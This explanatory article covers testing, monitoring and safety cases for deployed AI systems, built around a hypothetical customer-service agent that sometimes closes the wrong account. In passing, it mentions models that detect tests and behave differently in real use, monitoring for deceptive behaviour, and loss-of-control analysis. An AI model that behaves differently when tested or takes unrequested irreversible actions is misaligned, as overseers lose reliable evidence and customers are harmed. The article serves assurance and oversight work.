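# Testing, monitoring and controlling deployed AI systems to prevent rare harms

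## What rare harms are and how AI systems are tested and monitored

A rare harm is damage that an AI system causes so seldom per use that ordinary testing will probably miss it. Once millions of people use the system, the same damage can happen every day. Engineers try to prevent such harms before release by testing the system, searching for failures and estimating how often they occur. After release, they block dangerous actions, monitor live use and repair faults. Many of these practices come from ordinary software engineering, which developed for programs that behave far more predictably than AI systems do.

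The failure rate is the probability that one use of a system (a conversation, an action, a mile or an hour) produces the defined harm. Multiplying it by the number of uses gives the expected number of failures. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University digest of research from Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. At that volume, a failure rate of one in a million messages would mean about 2,500 failures a day, or one every 35 seconds. The service has grown since then, and CTV News reported in 2026 that its maker, OpenAI, had passed one billion active users.

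Test sets are tiny by comparison, usually hundreds to thousands of queries according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). A thousand queries have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning up a one-in-a-million failure, so a tester should expect a clean result whether the true rate is one in a million or zero. This holds even when the test queries come from the same mix as real ones, which they usually do not. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes most pre-release tests as too narrow, unrepresentative and recognizable to the model as tests.

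Suppose a company has a customer-service agent (an AI system that can use software tools as well as talk) that handles a million conversations a day. It can look up orders, issue refunds and close accounts. If it wrongly closes an account once in a million conversations, one customer a day loses an account, and a test suite of a thousand conversations will almost certainly not show the error. The company has to decide in advance whether one wrongful closure a day is tolerable.

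The multiplication gives an average, but failures can cluster. In August 2025 a routing error at the AI company Anthropic sent some requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers with the wrong configuration, which caused worse answers rather than injury. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the error affected about 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go back to the same wrong server, so some people were affected much more than others. About 30% of people using the coding tool Claude Code had at least one message misrouted, while on Google's cloud service the error affected fewer than four requests in a million. A failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what it counts and where it was measured.

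### Three things people call an edge case

Strictly, an edge case is an unusual input or situation that the designers did not plan for or test. People also use the term for failures with different causes, which need different tests.

Some inputs are rare. Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics program at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, quotes an estimate from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a random sample of a thousand messages would contain none about nine times in ten, but 2.5 billion messages a day would include 250,000. The estimate doesn't measure how often the system replies badly to such messages. Engineers call the inputs and situations that a system meets in real use, along with their frequencies, its operational profile. Testers can make up for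 rarity in that profile by deliberately collecting unusual inputs, but only those that somebody thinks of.

Other failures are rare outputs on ordinary inputs. A language model writes one word at a time, calculating a probability for each possible next word and then drawing one at random, usually after discarding the least likely candidates. The same question can therefore get a different answer each time, and occasionally a bad one. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a given query produces a given behavior its elicitation probability. They found that for many queries this chance was below 1% but above zero, even for requests that the model nearly always refused. A tester who runs such a query once will usually miss the failure. Finding it takes many runs of the same input, and testing a wider collection of inputs may not help.

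The remaining kind comes from combinations of system, user and circumstances that are each unremarkable. In the spring of 2026, for example, Anthropic's engineers tried to save time and money by making Claude Code discard a model's old reasoning when somebody returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the tool keep discarding reasoning at every later turn of that session, and the model became forgetful and repetitive. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the change got past human and automated code review, several layers of automated tests and the staff's own use of the product. The bug appeared only in sessions resumed after the long break, and an unrelated experiment hid it in most of the staff's sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause.

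The customer-service agent could fail in a similar way. Suppose that 1% of conversations resume after a long pause, 1% concern a shared account, and 1% involve a timeout in the order-lookup tool. If these conditions are independent, all three occur together in one conversation in a million, which at this company means once a day. A team could test each condition thoroughly without ever testing all three together.

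### Models, systems and the work of checking them

The Claude Code episode also illustrates the difference between a model and a system. The model is the trained network that turns text into probabilities for the next word. The system is the model plus everything around it, including the standing instructions (the system prompt), tools, memory, settings, servers and safeguards. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in its products, and developers who used the same models directly through its programming interface saw no effect. A good test result for a model is therefore weak evidence about a product built on it. The company with the customer-service agent still has to test the agent, even if the laboratory that supplied the model tested it carefully.

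Testing, verification and validation have different meanings. Testing means running a system on chosen inputs and judging the results. The judge, which may be a person, a program or another model, is called a grader, or a "test oracle" in software engineering. Verification means checking whether the system meets its written requirements. Validation means checking whether it does what people need in real use, which includes checking whether the requirements are right.

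Suppose the company requires its agent to close an account only after the customer has typed a confirmation. Verification checks that the agent always waits for this confirmation. Validation might reveal that some customers who type "yes, close it" mean their complaint, not their account, so an agent that passes verification can still close accounts that customers want to keep.

Monitoring means measuring a system's behavior and effects after people have started using it. Monitoring alone doesn't prevent harm, since the company may learn that the agent closed the wrong account only after it has happened. Runtime control inspects or limits inputs, outputs or actions while the system is running, before they take effect. For instance, a runtime check can hold every account closure until a second program has compared it with the customer's request.

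### Why AI strains ordinary software assurance

Conventional software tests check whether a program produces the output its specification requires for a given input. Commey (2026) argues in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* that applications built on language models break nearly every assumption behind this method.

Nobody can write a complete specification of how an AI system should respond. Two replies can both be right without sharing any wording, and a short answer that suits one customer will fail another. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) conclude in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that a test for an agent has to accept a range of legitimate behavior while still catching real failures. Metamorphic testing partly addresses this by checking a relation between outputs instead of looking for a single correct output. For example, rewording a request should not change whether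 the agent closes an account. This is worth checking because paraphrasing, formatting and minor wording changes can shift a model's behavior unexpectedly, according to the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026). However, metamorphic testing can miss errors because two consistent answers can both be wrong.

Outputs can also vary on the same input. Engineers can turn off the random draw by setting a model's "temperature" to zero, which makes it always take the most probable word, but answers from commercial services still differ from run to run. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of this remaining variation to server load. Servers process many people's requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which numbers are added. Computers store numbers to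 a limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. One customer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the service is. A failed test run may point to a real defect, an unlucky draw or a temporary condition on the server. Huo and colleagues note that current testing tools give little help in replaying a run to find out which.

Retraining a model or editing its instructions can change behavior that nobody meant to change. Commey added generic rules that developers would expect to help to the prompts of two small models. On a task that required answers with citations from supplied documents, one model fell from 26 passes out of 30 to 9. Stricter instructions about output format, however, improved both models at extracting data. Anthropic had a similar problem in a full-scale product when it told Claude Code to keep its final replies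 to 100 words unless the task required more. Weeks of internal testing showed no loss. Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations only after users complained. One of them showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction four days after shipping it.

Thirty cases were enough to reveal a drop from 26 to 9, but they and most test suites now in use would be useless for detecting an edit that raised wrongful closures from one in a million to ten in a million. Perhaps the most awkward consequence for rare harms is that evidence a team gathered at great expense about last month's version may not hold for this month's.

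Agents add to the difficulty because they work through a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and results, which Huo and colleagues call a trajectory, and an early mistake may surface only dozens of steps later. The final message to the customer can look fine even though the trajectory includes a closure that nobody requested. Developers also have no agreed way to tell when they have tested an agent enough. They can measure what share of a program's code their tests run, but this is a poor guide to the choices a model makes. In the open-source agent projects that Huo and colleagues cite, only 7–8% of tests covered areas such as security, privacy and resilience.

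### From software operations to NIST AI 800-4

Developers were monitoring software after release before modern AI existed. By 2008 they were settling on DevOps, which joins development to day-to-day operations, with automated tests throughout. Machine-learning operations, or MLOps, later brought automated monitoring to conventional machine-learning systems, such as those that score loans or flag fraud. Firms have since proposed "LLMOps" for language models and "AgentOps" for agents. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) recount this history in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* and judge that such tools cover only a small part of what advanced AI systems need.

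NIST AI 800-4, released in March 2026 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines monitoring broadly as any type of measurement, possibly continuous, including tracking, evaluation and data collection. The post-deployment period begins when a system enters "at least partial working operation," so a trial with a small share of customers counts. The publication covers the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, but not wider economic trends or the general spread of AI.

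Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories and attach a question to each. The last column below applies them to the invented agent.

| Category | Question | What the company might measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | The share of closures that the account holder really wanted |
| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Outages, slow replies and tool timeouts |
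| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | Whether customers understand what they are confirming |
| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Attempts to get another person's account closed |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Whether closures and refunds follow consumer law |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups lose access to services more than others |

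A single wrongful closure could belong in several rows, and Rao and colleagues accept that the categories overlap. They built the categories from a review of 87 papers and from three workshops in April and May 2025, which brought together more than 200 people from government, industry, universities and civil society. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements and excerpts from the papers by theme. The categories describe what practitioners find difficult, but they do not measure how well any monitoring method works. The review includes papers only up to June 2025, before much of the recent growth in the use of agents.

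NIST's *New Report* describes best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary as still "nascent." One participant complained that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others said they lacked reliable correct answers to compare live outputs with. This is a serious gap for rare harms, because the company may learn that a closure was wrong only when the customer complains. Participants also struggled to collect usable logs from systems spread over many machines and to detect drift, a change over time in the inputs, the system or the world that alters how often the system fails. The announcement lists methods for detecting deceptive behavior among the underexplored areas. Practitioners broadly agree that they need to monitor AI systems, but they have few methods whose accuracy has been established.

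A team works to prevent rare harms throughout a system's life. It first defines the harms it must prevent and how often it could tolerate each one, then works out how much testing would support a claim that the system stays within those limits. It searches for failures, estimates the rates of those too rare to observe in testing, and releases the system in stages. Once the system is live, the team blocks harmful actions, monitors use, and repairs what goes wrong. It must also ask whether people value the outcomes and how much its evidence can establish.

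## Deciding which harms to prevent and how often they may occur

A company can't test its system for harm in general, so it has to decide which failures matter most. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (Jackson, 2009) gives the example of a shopping site. A dependable site may show the wrong advertisements, return bad search results and occasionally lose items from a shopping cart, but it must never bill the wrong amount or leak a customer's card details.

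To work through the same choice for the customer-service agent, suppose it belongs to an online shop and handles 2 million conversations a month, rather than the million a day imagined earlier. It closes an account in 0.5% of them, or 10,000 a month. The shop most wants to prevent the agent from irreversibly closing the wrong account. It will tolerate this in one conversation in a million, or two a month.

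### Listing the harms

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) begins with losses. A loss is damage to anything that people with a stake in the system value and find unacceptable to lose. Analysts list these people, ask what each values, and define a loss for each answer. A customer of the shop might value store credit and the receipts needed for warranty claims, while the shop values its reputation. The list of losses depends on whom the analysts ask, and hazard analysis can't settle that choice because it is a question about values.

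The next step is to name the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Here, the hazard is that the shop has permanently closed an account that its holder wants to keep. A customer who never shops there again may lose nothing, but one whose washing machine breaks the following week loses the receipt. The shop can control whether it closes the account, but not whether the machine breaks. Leveson and Thomas advise listing no more than about seven to ten hazards and not using the word "unsafe" in any of them, because the list is meant to define what unsafe means.

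### Tracing how the system could cause them

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with a system's components and works up to the effects of their failures. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) divides it into five steps. Analysts divide the system into components, record each one's purpose, list how it could fail and with what effect, score the risk, and plan countermeasures. In the shop, one component is the tool that looks up accounts. A database fault could make it return the wrong record, and the agent would then close the wrong customer's account.

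In FMEA, analysts score a failure by rating its severity, likelihood and detectability from 1 to 5 and multiplying the ratings. This works poorly for rare harms. On the scale that Sulaman and colleagues used, the lowest likelihood rating stands for one in 10,000. If the shop applied that scale to conversations, a fault that wrongly closed two accounts a month would get the same likelihood rating as one that wrongly closed 200. FMEA also considers only one cause at a time, so it would probably miss a wrongful closure that requires a long pause, a shared account and a tool timeout together.

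System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, starts from commands instead of parts. Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers that send commands to a process and receive feedback about it. The shop's agent is a controller, the account database is the process, and the lookup tool supplies the feedback. For each command, the analysts consider four ways it could create a hazard. Leveson and Thomas call each hazardous case an unsafe control action. The table applies the four ways to the agent's command to close an account.

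| Type of unsafe control action | Example in the shop |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give the command | The agent leaves an account open after its holder reports that a thief is using it |
| The controller gives the command | The agent closes one account when the customer meant another |
| The command comes too early, too late or out of order | The agent closes the account before the customer has confirmed |
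| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | Does not apply to a single command such as closing, but a temporary lock could last too long |

Each row has to name the controller, the type of error, the command, the circumstances and the hazard that could follow. The circumstances matter because closing an account is usually what the customer wants.

Analysts then look for reasons each unsafe action might happen. Suppose a customer has a personal account and an old work account, signs in to the personal one and asks the agent to close "my old account." The lookup tool lists both accounts with the most recently used first, as its designers intended. The agent picks the first, asks for confirmation without naming the account, and closes the personal account when the customer types "yes." Every part met its specification, so an FMEA that looks for broken parts could easily miss this case.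 Leveson and Thomas describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander in similar terms. The spacecraft's landing legs normally produced false sensor signals as they unfolded, but the software requirements didn't mention this. The software registered the signals as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 meters above the surface.

STPA identifies dangerous commands but doesn't estimate how likely or severe their consequences are, so *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017), a study of automated vehicles, treats it as a complement to conventional risk assessment. STPA's diagrams also tend to leave out physical relationships, such as how a fire could spread between neighboring parts. In the shop, an inventory of parts might reveal that the record of closures and its backup are on the same disk, which a diagram of commands and feedback probably wouldn't show.

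Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. But Sulaman and colleagues found that STPA and FMEA gave similar results when applied to the same collision-avoidance system. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), people using STPA were 12% more effective on average than people using FMEA, but took 22 minutes longer. Neither study involved a language model. For an agent whose errors often come from miscommunication between working parts, STPA looks like the better place to start, with FMEA as a check on the parts themselves. The driverless-car company Waymo lists both among its methods in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), and values STPA for hazards that arise from non-obvious interactions.

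Researchers have recently started to apply STPA to the most capable AI models. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), for example, uses it to derive a requirement that safeguards always keep pace with a deployed model's actual capabilities. Some teams also have language models do part of the hazard analysis, which adds another system that can fail. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool and identifies hazards including a model call that nobody logs and a tampered system description that steers the analysis.

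### Defining a failure

The hazard still has to be turned into a rule for sorting conversations into failures and successes. A rule that the agent fails if it "closes an account inappropriately" is too vague. A grader applying it to the conversation with the customer who had two accounts would see that the customer asked for a closure, the agent requested confirmation, the customer gave it, and the agent politely reported success. Nothing there looks inappropriate, so the grader would pass it.

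A precise rule can be just as bad. The shop could define a failure as any closure without a typed confirmation. A program could check this perfectly, but the conversation would still pass. Jackson gives the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed at Warsaw in 1993. Its designers wanted to stop pilots from using reverse thrust in the air, but they wrote the requirement in terms of signals from turning wheels. On a wet runway the wheels slid without turning, so the software kept reverse thrust disabled and the aircraft ran off the end. Jackson argues that critical requirements should describe effects in the world, such as being on the ground, because the closer a requirement is to the software, the less it may have to do with what people care about.

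For the shop, the relevant effect is the one on the account holder. A better definition is that a conversation fails if the agent permanently closes an account whose holder never asked to close it or withdrew the request before the closure. This covers the customer with two accounts, and also an impostor who signs in with a stolen password.

The grader needs instructions for applying this definition to records:

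1. Find the number of the closed account in the tool log, and compare it with the account that the customer described.
2. Check how the shop established that this person was the account holder.
3. Read everything up to the moment of closure for signs of a misunderstanding or a change of mind.
4. If the records leave any of these points open, count the case as a failure until someone has contacted the account holder.

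The fourth instruction prevents missing records from making the agent look safer. The shop also has to decide in advance how to count borderline cases. If staff can fully restore an account, the closure wasn't irreversible, so they log it separately. They do the same when a runtime check blocks a wrongful closure. A conversation in which the agent wrongly closes two accounts counts as one failure, because the shop has set its limit per conversation.

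### Setting a tolerable rate

Since the agent can close the wrong account only when it closes an account, the shop can also express its limit per closure:

2 wrongful closures ÷ 10,000 closures = 1 in 5,000

One in a million conversations and one in 5,000 closures both amount to two customers a month, but only while closures stay at 0.5% of conversations. If a price rise doubled closures to 20,000 a month and the agent made mistakes in the same share of them, four customers would lose accounts instead of two. The shop would exceed its limit even though the agent had become no less reliable. The shop should therefore write down the number of failures it will allow, the unit it counts them against and the period.

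Jackson describes dependability as a trade-off between benefits and risks, and notes that preventing every failure would usually cost too much. The shop might set a limit by reasoning that it can compensate two customers a month but not 200. It could set a much looser limit for refunds sent to the wrong card, because it can replace the money. These limits are judgments, and the shop should record who made them and why.

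The shop must also be able to check the limit. The US Federal Aviation Administration once specified that a new air-traffic control system could be down for no more than three seconds a year. According to Jackson, collecting the data to confirm this would have taken 10 years. The agency later relaxed the figure to five minutes, and eventually canceled the system after spending several billion dollars. The shop's limit would also be hard to check by sampling ordinary conversations, because it would take millions of them.

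### Choosing a grader

A program can compare account numbers in all 10,000 closures at almost no cost, but it can't determine what a customer meant. A person can judge that, but at three minutes per closure the work would take 500 hours a month. A language model can read every conversation and interpret what the customer meant, but it makes mistakes and may misread a customer in the same way the agent did.

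The shop can describe any grader by its catch rate, the share of true failures it flags, and its false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases it flags. Suppose a model grader has a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%, and the agent is exactly at its limit. Each month the grader would flag about 100 harmless closures and, on average, 1.8 wrongful ones. A person could review these in about five hours, so a model followed by a human reviewer is a reasonable choice for the shop.

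The catch rate matters more for the safety claim. If the model caught only half of all wrongful closures and the reviewer confirmed two in a month, the true number would probably be nearer four. Real wrongful closures are too rare for the shop to measure the catch rate well, so it would need to plant fake ones in the records and count how many the model flags.

### Making the safety case

A safety case records these decisions and the test results in a single document that others can challenge. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organized argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its main components are a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument explaining why the evidence supports the claim.

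The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) says that developers should state exactly which properties they promise, preferably with numbers, and which assumptions about the system's environment the promise depends on. The report adds that testing alone is usually not enough to support such a promise, so developers should combine it with analysis.

The shop might claim that the current version of its agent, with its present tools and instructions, irreversibly closes the wrong account in no more than one conversation in a million. It would argue that the hazard analysis found the main ways this could happen, that safeguards cover each of them, and that testing would have revealed a rate above the limit. Its evidence would include the hazard analysis, the test records and the grader's measured catch rate. It would assume, among other things, that customers keep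 using the shop much as they do now.

Assumptions need as much scrutiny as test results. Leveson and Thomas mention an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had determined that a cell would vent only once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

The safety organization UL first published UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, in 2020. The standard bases its whole evaluation on a safety case, in which developers have to make their own argument that the product is safe. It includes long lists of hazards and pitfalls for them to consider, but doesn't prescribe a design or a number of test miles.

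AI researchers later took up the idea. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) examined several kinds of argument a developer might make, including that a system is completely unable to cause a catastrophe. The shop could make a modest version of this argument by letting its agent suspend accounts but not permanently close them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage companies to produce safety cases and share them.

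OpenAI began working toward safety cases in the autumn of 2026. In September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which followed in November, requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to use by staff, and again before its release.

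Critics of safety cases, including Leveson in 2011, object that a team asked to argue that its system is safe will look for evidence that it is. One example is the safety case for the Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the critical dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe anyway.

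Defenders of safety cases reply that reviewers should look for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or the evidence might not support it. A complaint from a customer who lost an account would count directly against the shop's claim. Finding that the grader never saw the tool logs would undermine the evidence. A reviewer might also accept every test result but point out that no test customer had two accounts, so the results are weak evidence about customers who do.

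This is a good answer if the reviewers are independent and have enough time. The National Research Council suggested that reviewing a case should cost at most a tenth as much as building it. That may be enough to check the developer's reasoning, but finding a danger that the developer never considered could take much longer. Reviewers can also miss defeaters, so a case may still be wrong even if they find none. When they find one, the developer has to answer it or change the claim. The shop could test how its system handles customers with two accounts, or restrict its claim to customers with one account and send the others to a person.

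## Working out how much testing a safety claim needs

The shop wants to show that its agent stays within the limit of one wrongful closure per million conversations. The best result ordinary testing can give is a long run without a failure. The run supports the claim only if it is long enough that an agent exceeding the limit would probably fail at least once.

### The rule of three

An agent that fails in a share p of conversations gets through one conversation safely with probability 1 − p. If the conversations are independent, it gets through n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often choose n so that this probability is 5%, which gives a confidence level of 95%:

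n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

This approximation, called the rule of three, works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. For p of one in a million, the shop needs about 3 million conversations without a failure, or six weeks of its traffic. By the same rule, 1,000 conversations without a failure support a limit of only 3 in 1,000, which is 3,000 times the limit the shop wants.

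A confidence level of 95% means that an agent at the limit or worse would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the agent has a 95% chance of being within its limit. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a safety system that must fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. Showing this with 99% confidence takes 4,602 demands without a failure.

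Good agents often fail such a test. An agent that makes half as many errors as the limit allows has only a 22% chance of getting through 3 million conversations without a failure, and one that makes a tenth as many has a 74% chance. The shop could instead plan a test that allows one failure, which would take about 4.7 million conversations. It has to choose how many failures to allow before it starts, because extending the test whenever a failure turns up would give a bad agent extra chances to pass.

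The formula also works only if the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only half of them, an agent at the limit has one detected failure per 2 million conversations on average, so the shop needs 6 million test conversations. If the grader catches 90%, the shop needs 3.3 million. Teams can also correct a measured failure rate for the grader's errors if they know its error rates.

### Testing only where the harm can occur

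Counted per closure, the shop's limit is 1 in 5,000, so the rule of three requires only 15,000 closures without a failure.

Testing only account closures saves the shop money when it simulates conversations and saves time when people grade them. If a simulated conversation costs five cents, 15,000 would cost $750 and 3 million would cost $150,000. At three minutes each, human graders would need 750 hours for the closures and 150,000 hours for all the conversations. In live use there is no time saving, because the agent takes the same six weeks to close 15,000 accounts as to hold 3 million conversations.

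The 15,000 closures have to be representative of the ones the agent will carry out in real use. Suppose the shop tests a new version only on old conversations in which the previous version closed an account. The new version might also close accounts when customers only ask for a refund, and the test would miss those closures. It is safer to run the new version on a broad sample of conversations, find the cases where it tries to close an account, and concentrate the grading on those. Other methods can estimate rare failure rates from fewer samples, but they need further assumptions about how the model behaves.

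### When the test would take too long

Safety engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a computer allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Such a computer would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, so a test that stopped at the first failure would take more than a million years on one copy, or 114 years on 10,000 copies running at once. Butler and Finelli add that one failure is too few for a good estimate, and that projects can rarely afford more than 10 copies.

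The requirement is so strict because aircraft fleets fly for a great many hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculated that at a rate of one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Developers normally test a program by running it until it fails, fixing the fault and running it again. Reliability-growth models extrapolate from this history of failures to predict how reliable the latest version is. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to an experiment in which a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. On the fitted trend, each fix cut the failure rate to about a quarter of what it had been. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after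 23 fixes, but it would have to run for about 340,000 years to reveal the 23rd bug.

Debugging also brings diminishing returns. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analyzed, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to reveal the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the ones that remain are harder to find and less worth fixing. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

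A fix can also introduce a new fault, which most growth models don't account for. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, recommends treating a repaired program as a new one and counting only the failure-free running since the last repair. If the shop's agent wrongly closes an account after 2 million conversations and the team rewrites its instructions, the count goes back to zero. Growth models are more useful for planning. Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted them to 51 months of Waymo road-test data on how often human drivers had to take over, and concluded that the models could help developers plan their testing.

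Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but that engineers can test quickly. A flight computer handles 10 inputs a second and can't be slowed down. If a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same requirement would be 1.3 years. At one input a month, it would be 16 days. Butler and Finelli consider these figures optimistic, since slow systems usually take longer to process each input and somebody still has to judge the answers.

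The shop's agent fits this exception fairly well, because its limit is much looser than an aircraft's and the shop can simulate many conversations at once. Systems that act only in emergencies also fit it. At the British nuclear plant Sizewell B, the software that shuts down the reactor was originally supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Bishop and colleagues recount that experts couldn't agree on whether the evidence supported this figure. A review of the whole plant, which also had a simpler hardware shutdown system, found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable. After regulators had licensed the plant, engineers ran representative tests that supported the looser figure with high confidence.

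Computing has become much cheaper since 1993. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review of their earlier paper, observed that engineers could by then simulate very long tests. More of the remaining doubt therefore concerned the grader and the test harness (the software that runs the tests and records the results). The shop might think there is a 5% chance that its harness sends the grader incomplete tool logs, which would hide every wrongful closure. A billion clean conversations wouldn't reduce that doubt, because a broken harness would produce clean results too. The shop would do better to spend the money planting fake failures in the records, as it would to measure its grader's catch rate.

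Other engineers had cited the 1993 paper as showing that nobody could support a claim stricter than about one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini deny having set any such limit. They say the strictest claim engineers can support depends on the system, the evidence they can collect about it and what they know about similar systems.

Littlewood and Strigini also describe a dispute about whether to use numbers at all. Some engineers they respect think that nobody can measure the probability of design faults, and that asking for a number wastes money and encourages self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone quantifies it, and that even choosing between two sets of good practices depends on which makes accidents less likely. They seem right about the shop, since two closures a month call for a different decision than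 200 do, but any estimate is only as reliable as its assumptions.

### How many miles a driverless car must drive

In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same formula to cars. In 2013, crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

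Since driverless cars will eventually be involved in deaths, Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to estimate the death rate to within 20%. This would require observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars about 400 years. At the time, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles on their own.

By June 2026 the successor to that project, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. This distance is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's minimum, but it doesn't show that the cars cause fewer deaths, because the minimum applies only if nobody dies and is based on a national rate of road deaths that includes motorcycles, trucks and freeways. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets in the cities where it operates, and acknowledges that it hasn't driven far enough there for a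 statistically significant result on deaths alone.

The evidence on more common harms is much stronger. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. It also reports 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. These results fit Kalra and Paddock's calculation that a few million miles could be enough to test claims about injuries and crashes, though not deaths.

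An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found a similar pattern in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people typically report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher.

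Even with so many miles, the researchers had trouble deciding which crashes to count. Companies had to report very minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, while human drivers report only about half of their crashes. The IIHS team reviewed 736 crashes involving several companies and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies didn't publish how far their cars had driven without a human driver.

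### How the assumptions break

The rule of three requires independent tests. The shop might produce its 15,000 closures by writing 150 scenarios and having a language model reword each one 100 times. If the agent handles every version of a scenario the same way, the shop has effectively run only 150 tests, which support a limit of 1 in 50 closures instead of 1 in 5,000. Real conversations can also fail together, for example when a server fault affects thousands at once.

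The tests must also match the operational profile. Suppose the agent makes a mistake in 1 of every 100 closures for customers with two accounts, and never otherwise. If these customers account for 1% of closures, the overall rate is 1 in 10,000, which is within the limit. If the shop then buys a competitor and their share rises to 10%, the rate becomes 1 in 1,000. Ten people a month would then lose accounts, even though the agent hasn't changed.

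*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter on evaluating safety-critical systems, points out that programs contain many sharp choice points, so a slight change in the inputs may cause a large change in behavior. It rejects the idea that engineers can accept a slightly wrong profile of use in exchange for slightly lower confidence. Language models add a further problem, because a model that can detect a test may behave differently in real use even if the tests match the profile perfectly.

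Finally, the system has to stay the same throughout the test. If the shop edits its agent's instructions every two weeks, each version handles only about a million conversations, which can support a limit of 3 in a million at best. Combining the versions gives more conversations, but the result describes their average performance and could hide a bad new version among several good old ones. Waymo combines its software releases because, it says, dividing the miles among them would leave too few for each comparison. It also says it evaluates every new release separately before using it. The combined figures are good evidence about the service to date but weaker evidence about future releases.

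### Starting from what engineers already know

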